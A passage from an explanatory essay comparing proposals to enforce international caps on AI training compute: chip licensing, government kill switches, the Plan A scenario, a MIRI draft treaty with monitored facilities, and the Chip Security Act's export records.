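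Licenses alone couldn't enforce the training cap as the essay's appendixes define it. A model's total includes all the computation that contributed to it, such as the training of another model that produced its data. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then uses its answers to train a second model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The second model's total is at least 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is over the cap, although neither training run exceeds it. Computation spent on rejected trial models doesn't count toward the final model's total, but a chip's meter would still deduct it. The agency would therefore need records of how the models were made, as well as the number of licenses used.

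Al Ramiah and colleagues include licensing in their proposed "Pause Button." A national regulator or treaty body would set compute quotas and stop renewing licenses during a pause. They rate firmware-based licensing as easy to introduce, possibly within a year (Petrie's best-case estimate), but give it a low score for tamper resistance. Their plan would also use a global chip registry, customer checks, audits and limits on chip production.

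Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centers would first register with the government and submit to inspections. Eventually, cryptographic software would let either the United States or China halt the chips in those data centers at any time, possibly through licenses that need signatures from both countries. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the technology may not be ready in time and says cruder kill switches could be used until it is. The plan's supporters don't expect governments to adopt it soon, and in its scenario serious political interest comes in 2028 or 2029.

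If either country could halt the chips, the threat of an immediate response would discourage cheating. But either could also shut down the other's data centers over an unrelated dispute. If both depended on AI to a similar degree, each might hesitate to act first, but a country that depended on it less would have an advantage.

A draft international agreement that Aaron Scher and his coauthors published in November 2025 depends more on inspection. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. The agreement would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require operators to keep clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s in monitored facilities. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit, so inspectors could focus on larger clusters. Countries could apply these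 rules without waiting for new hardware, but they would have to find existing chips and let inspectors in.

| Proposal | Role of control through the chip | Role of inspection and records |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the Future Human** | Regular permission for large, fast-linked clusters | Registration of training runs and reports of computation |
| **Al Ramiah and colleagues** | Licenses that an authority can refuse to renew | Chip registry, customer checks and audits |
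| **Plan A** | A later addition that lets either country halt the chips | The main safeguard at first |
| **Draft agreement by Scher and coauthors** | Not essential | Chip tracking and monitored facilities |

The Chip Security Act could provide some of the records that these plans need. It would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues that the department should be required to do this because the records could later help verify a treaty. But the Act exempts chips in the United States, so the records would leave out American data centers, which China would want any treaty to cover.
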